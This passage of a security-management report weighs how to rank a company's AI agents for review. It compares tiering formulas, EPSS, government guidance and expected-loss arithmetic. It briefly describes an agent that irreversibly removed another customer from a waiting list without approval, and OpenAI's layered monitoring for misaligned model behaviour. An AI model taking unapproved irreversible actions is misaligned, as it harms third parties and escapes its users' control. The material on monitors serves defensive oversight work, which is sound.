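ARC's rule works better for choosing controls than for allocating review hours. An agent that can move money needs a payment limit even if it is otherwise harmless, and software can impose such limits on 570 agents. But the controls for ARC's top tier also include outside validation and sometimes board approval, and boards won't want to approve that many agents.

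Narayanan and Nagaraj use a weighted score instead:

R = 0.6 · I · A + 0.4 · T

I is impact, from 1 to 10. A is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). T is a weighted count of the agent's tools, capped at 20. The weights run from 0.5 for a tool that only reads internal data to 5 for one that makes irreversible changes. The maximum score is 38. Agents that score 28.5 or more go into the top tier, and those below 15.2 go into the lowest. In the invented bank used as an example, four agents are in the top tier, six in the middle and seven in the lowest, which a team could manage.

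The cap on T keeps an agent from ranking high just because it has many harmless tools. Narayanan and Nagaraj's test case is a company-wide indexer of logs and documents, with 60 read-only tools. The tools add up to 30, which the cap reduces to T = 20. With I = 2 and A = 1, the indexer scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2, well within the lowest tier. ARC would put the same indexer in the top tier if it can read regulated data or the company's most valuable secrets, as a company-wide indexer probably can.

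The two rules disagree because Narayanan and Nagaraj's score has no separate term for how sensitive the data is. Their impact score measures the harm from a wrong or manipulated *output*, so an agent that only retrieves information scores low however much it can read. Even an impact of 10 would give the indexer only 14 points, still in the lowest tier. Agents in that tier have their outputs checked but don't get the prompt injection tests that top-tier agents get. That is a serious gap for an agent that reads documents from across the company, some of which outsiders probably wrote.

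Under this formula, an agent whose every action needs a person's approval can score at most 14. An agent whose log a person reads once a day (A = 3) can score at most 26, so it can't reach the top tier even if it makes wire transfers, and that money may be impossible to recover by the time someone reads the log.

A team could correct for this by rating each agent twice and using the higher rating. One rating would cover the harm the agent might do by itself, which supervision helps prevent, and the other would cover what a thief could do with its credential, which supervision hardly helps prevent. ARC instead needs a way to rank agents within its top tier, and counting each agent's high scores would be a start. Among Liu and colleagues' top-tier examples, the autonomous and physical agents have four high scores each, the tool-using agent has two and the decision support agent has one.

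### How much likelihood adds to severity

Teams that fix software flaws have long had a similar problem and have much better data on it. The standard severity score, CVSS, runs from 0 to 10, and a simple policy is to fix everything rated 7 or higher. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) instead estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw in the next 30 days.

Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* compares the two approaches, and the company's *Performance* page has newer figures for severity. Empirical Security helped create EPSS and sells support for it.

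| Rule for choosing flaws to fix | Share of all flaws fixed | Share of exploited flaws covered | Share of fixes that were for exploited flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS 7 or higher, 2025 | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| EPSS version 4, 2025 | 6% | About 75% | 47% |
| CVSS 7 or higher, January–May 2026 | 50.5% | 76.8% | 5.1% |
| CVSS 9 or higher, January–May 2026 | 14.4% | 40.4% | 9.5% |

Fixing half of all flaws at random would cover about half of the exploited ones, and choosing by severity raises coverage only to about 75%. EPSS reached the same coverage with about an eighth of the work. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced version 5 for June 2026. On a measure where random guessing scores about 0.025 and a perfect ranking scores 1, version 5 scored 0.633 and version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data. The announcement gives no corresponding figures for effort or coverage.

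Like a severity score, an agent's permissions don't show how likely an incident is, so ranking by permissions alone could waste many reviews. But nobody has the data to build an equivalent of EPSS for agents yet. EPSS draws on evidence of about 12,000 exploited flaws a month, and each flaw has a public identifier, so reports from many companies can improve the same estimate. A fleet of 1,000 agents might have ten incidents a year, and no other company runs the same agents with the same permissions.

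EPSS also counts every exploited flaw equally, whereas a team protecting agents cares at least as much about the size of the loss. Version 3 of EPSS became slightly less accurate over two years, according to Empirical Security, so a model for agents would need regular retraining too.

A team can already use EPSS for the software its agents depend on, since version 5 scores every published flaw (more than 318,000), including any in tool servers. For the agents themselves, it has to rely on cruder signs of how likely exploitation is, such as whether an agent reads text from outside or has a webhook that anyone can trigger.

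### Rating actions or models instead of agents

In joint guidance that CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, announced on 1 May, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to classify agents' actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. They don't sort the agents themselves into tiers. A person should approve high-impact actions in advance, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are.

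This is more precise than rating whole agents when an agent has forty tools and only one can do serious damage. It can also prevent harm by agents whose jobs look harmless. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user hadn't explicitly approved the removal, and the agent couldn't reverse it.

Approvals take time, though. Suppose 1,000 agents make 100 tool calls a day each, and 0.8% of the calls are irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample. That makes 800 approvals a day. At one minute each, they would take about 13 hours a day, or about 870 hours a quarter. The agents' users could do most of this work instead of the security team, but people who approve that many requests soon stop reading them. The company would have to reserve approvals for actions that are irreversible and could do serious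 damage.

The guidance doesn't help a team choose thirty agents to review, because a company that followed it literally would have no high-risk agents. It does suggest that the team should consider removing an agent's dangerous access before spending a week studying the agent.

A third option is to set the threshold by model. According to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), the company monitors every evaluation and every run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its models that are at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

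More capable models don't necessarily misbehave more often. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra got roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitoring the more capable model more closely still makes sense if its failures could each do more than twice as much harm, which is plausible for a model that is better at breaking into computers.

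A capability threshold is simple and requires no forms. But it can't rank an ordinary company's agents if 600 of them run on the same model. It would also exclude an agent that issues refunds but runs on an older, weaker model. For most companies, model capability is more useful as a reason to rate agents again when they switch to a new model.

Other companies could also copy OpenAI's layered monitoring. Activation probes, which read a model's internal state, come first, followed by a reviewing model, an investigating agent, an automated investigation and then the human response. A company that rents its models usually can't run the probes, but it can have software check every action and send only the suspicious ones to people.

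### Risk removed per hour

Suppose that in a fleet of 1,000 agents, ten have an expected loss of $200,000 a year each and the other 990 have an expected loss of $1,000 each. The ten account for $2 million of the $2.99 million total, or 67%. A team that divided its review hours in proportion to expected loss would spend about two thirds of them on those ten agents.

A deep review takes 40 hours and removes 60% of an agent's risk. Reviewing all ten saves $1.2 million a year for 400 hours of work, or $3,000 an hour. The team could instead spend 100 hours setting up baseline controls for the other 990, such as short-lived credentials and a list of approved tools. If these controls remove half of those agents' risk, they save $495,000 a year, or $4,950 an hour. The baseline should therefore come first, even though the agents it protects account for only a third of the fleet's risk.

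Which of the two options saves more per hour depends on the assumptions. The table shows how much each assumption would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the two to save the same amount.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Value at which the options are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Hours to set up the baseline | 100 | 165 |
| Risk the baseline removes | 50% | 30% |
| Expected loss of each ordinary agent | $1,000 | $606 |
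| Number of ordinary agents | 990 | 600 |
| Hours per deep review | 40 | 24 |
| Expected loss of each powerful agent | $200,000 | $330,000 |
| Risk a deep review removes | 60% | 99% |

Several of these values are close to the original ones. A baseline could easily take 165 hours instead of 100. In a fleet with fewer than 600 ordinary agents, deep reviews come first if the baseline takes as long to set up as it does in a larger fleet. But better reviews alone would rarely change the order, since they would have to remove more than 99% of an agent's risk.

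The example also counts only the security team's time. If the baseline breaks agents and each of the 990 owners spends four minutes fixing one, the extra 66 hours or so cancel the baseline's advantage. At half an hour per owner, the baseline would save only about $830 an hour. Deep reviews also take owners' time, but only for ten agents.

Deep reviews save less under two other assumptions. If the team picks some of the wrong agents, so that only five of its ten reviews go to powerful ones, the saving falls to about $1,500 an hour. If the baseline also halves the powerful agents' risk, the baseline saves $14,950 an hour, and a deep review afterwards saves $1,500 an hour because it removes 60% of a smaller risk.

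Removing access can be better than either option. If the team finds that a powerful agent doesn't need its administrator rights, and removing them takes two hours and cuts the agent's expected loss by 60%, that saves $60,000 per hour of work. It also lowers the maximum loss the agent can cause, which matters most when losses are heavy-tailed.

A team that can do thirty deep reviews a quarter has 1,200 hours, which covers the baseline and the ten reviews and leaves 700 hours. The order of those two tasks then matters less than how the team uses the remaining time. Deep reviews of ordinary agents would be a poor use of it, because each would take 40 hours and save $600 a year, or $15 per hour of work, which is less than the reviewer's pay. With the baseline in place, the saving would be only $7.50 per hour.

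The same reasoning shows when to stop doing deep reviews. If an hour of staff time costs $100, a deep review costs $4,000 and pays for itself within a year only if the agent's expected loss exceeds about $6,700. Real fleets don't divide neatly into two groups. If the fleet's expected losses total $3 million and follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 2, about 81 agents are above that level, and they account for 73% of the risk. At thirty reviews a quarter, reviewing them all would take about eight months. These figures depend on expected losses that nobody can measure precisely, so a team should try a range of values before relying on the ranking.

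### A plan for one quarter

For the fleet of 1,000, the team could divide its 1,200 hours like this:

| Work | What it covers | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline controls | Every agent | 100 |
| Deep reviews | The ten highest-rated agents and ten shared components, such as tool servers | 800 |
| Random audits | 100 of the other 990 agents, at two hours each | 200 |
| Re-rating | Agents whose permissions, tools, model or connections have changed | 100 |

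The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend many controls that could go into the baseline. For example, companies should deny access to any agent or key that isn't in their registry, replace permanent credentials with temporary ones and stop agents from changing their own privileges. A person should also review any request to delete logs. The team should apply these rules at points that many agents share, such as the login system, because rules there also affect agents missing from the inventory.

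Denying access to unregistered agents can do damage too. If two fifths of a company's agents are unregistered, enforcing the rule overnight would stop many that people rely on. The team could start by recording which agents the rule would block and giving their owners a month to register them.

The rating used to pick the top ten agents should combine each agent's effective reach with some sign of how likely it is to cause an incident. Rating agents only by their own permissions would miss one like the mail sorter, which could trigger payments through other agents.

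Ratings also go out of date. Liu and colleagues recommend rating an agent again whenever its capabilities, tools or deployment context change. Narayanan and Nagaraj call for new tests after any edit to an agent's standing instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise companies to start agents with little access and autonomy and extend both in steps, and each step is a natural time to re-rate the agent.

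Agents can change even when nobody in the company deploys anything new. Iyer (2026), in *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams*, points out that providers update models, other companies' tools change and long-running agents accumulate memories. Iyer therefore recommends software that detects changes rather than a record that people fill in. Iyer bases this on an analysis of hypothetical teams, not observations of real ones, but a 2023 study that Iyer cites measured changes in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within three months.

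Reacting strongly to every change would be disruptive. Narayanan and Nagaraj would suspend an agent whenever its provider releases a new version of the model, until the agent passes its tests again, with no exceptions in the top two tiers. If all 17 agents in their hypothetical bank used the same model, the bank would have to stop them all, including those that execute trades and decide on credit. A company could instead keep the old version running while it tests the new one, if the provider allows it.

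Re-rating every agent by hand would take longer than the plan allows, even at ten minutes each. Software can recalculate an agent's weighted permissions whenever its permissions change, so people only review agents whose rating has risen enough to matter.

### What a clean audit proves

A random audit tests whether low ratings are correct. Suppose the team audits 100 of the 990 lower-rated agents and finds that none belonged near the top. If 27 of the 990 were misrated, a random sample of 100 would include none of them about 5% of the time. So even after a clean audit, the misrating rate could still be about 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of agents audited approximates this rate.

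At 3%, 27 agents would be misrated. If each had an expected loss of $200,000 a year, they would add $5.4 million a year, nearly twice the team's estimate for the whole fleet. To rule out ten misrated agents with the same confidence, the team would need about 255 audits. If only one agent were misrated, the team would have to audit 95% of the agents for a 95% chance of finding it.

Auditing low-rated agents can still be worth the time. If one in 100 of them actually has an expected loss of $200,000, then 100 audits find one on average. The audits and a deep review of that agent take 240 hours and save $120,000, or $500 an hour. That is much less than the $3,000 an hour from reviewing agents known to be powerful, but far more than the $15 an hour from deep reviews of ordinary ones. If staff time costs $100 an hour, audits save more than they cost when more than about one in 580 low-rated agents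 is misrated this badly.

One finding can also lead to many others, as a single check of the internet connection could have in Anthropic's tests. After finding one misrated agent, the team should look for others misrated for the same reason. Software can often do this in minutes.

As Anthropic's case showed, the auditor has to test the agent itself, not just reread its form. If auditors recognise only 70% of the misrated agents they examine, 100 audits that find no misrated agents allow for a misrating rate of about 4% instead of 3%.

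It makes sense to audit some suspicious groups more heavily, such as dormant agents that outsiders can start, but the team should keep that sample separate from the random one. If the two are mixed, the team can't use the results to estimate how many of the remaining agents are misrated.

### Attackers who change targets

The calculation of risk removed per hour assumes that a deep review of one agent doesn't affect the others. That is reasonable for accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong folder, because they aren't aimed at weak points. It is less reasonable for attacks, because attackers look for weak points, such as the minor tool in the Australian Signals Directorate's procurement example.

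Suppose two agents can both reach the payment system, and attackers have a 5% yearly chance of succeeding through whichever one they try. The team reviews one agent and cuts that chance to 2%. Attackers who notice will use the other agent, so the company's risk stays at 5%. It falls to 2% only after the team reviews the other agent too. The team should review all the routes to a valuable system together, or put a control on the system itself, such as requiring a person to approve new bank details.

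Attackers have less reason to switch targets when the alternatives lead to nothing valuable. In the fleet of 1,000, a deep review reduces a powerful agent's expected loss from $200,000 to $80,000, which is still 80 times an ordinary agent's. If attackers' gains are roughly proportional to the company's losses, they will keep trying the powerful agents. Guarding those agents is therefore unlikely to drive attackers to the meeting summariser, unless the summariser gives them access to something more valuable.

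This also matters more when more of the risk comes from attackers, and hijackings were rare in Pluto Security's findings. If attacks account for half of a powerful agent's expected loss, and every attack that a review prevents succeeds through another agent instead, the review saves $1,500 an hour rather than $3,000. That would strengthen the case for putting the baseline first, since a baseline leaves attackers fewer easy targets.

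Random audits do little to stop an intruder who has gained lasting access to a low-rated agent. If the team audits 100 of the 990 each quarter, it has about a 10% chance of picking that agent in any one quarter and about a 35% chance over a year. Automatic alerts can catch an intruder much faster, as one did at Cloudflare.

Employees may also adapt to the rules by splitting a powerful agent into several modest ones to avoid a deep review. ARC gives a system of several agents the highest tier of any of them, but that doesn't help if each agent looks modest by itself. The reviewer would have to rate the combined system.

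An owner could also understate an agent's impact or autonomy. Narayanan and Nagaraj require the chief risk officer or a delegate to countersign the impact score, but not the autonomy score. Under their formula, an owner can keep any agent out of the top tier by saying that somebody reads its log every day. An auditor can quickly check this claim by asking who read yesterday's log and what was in it.
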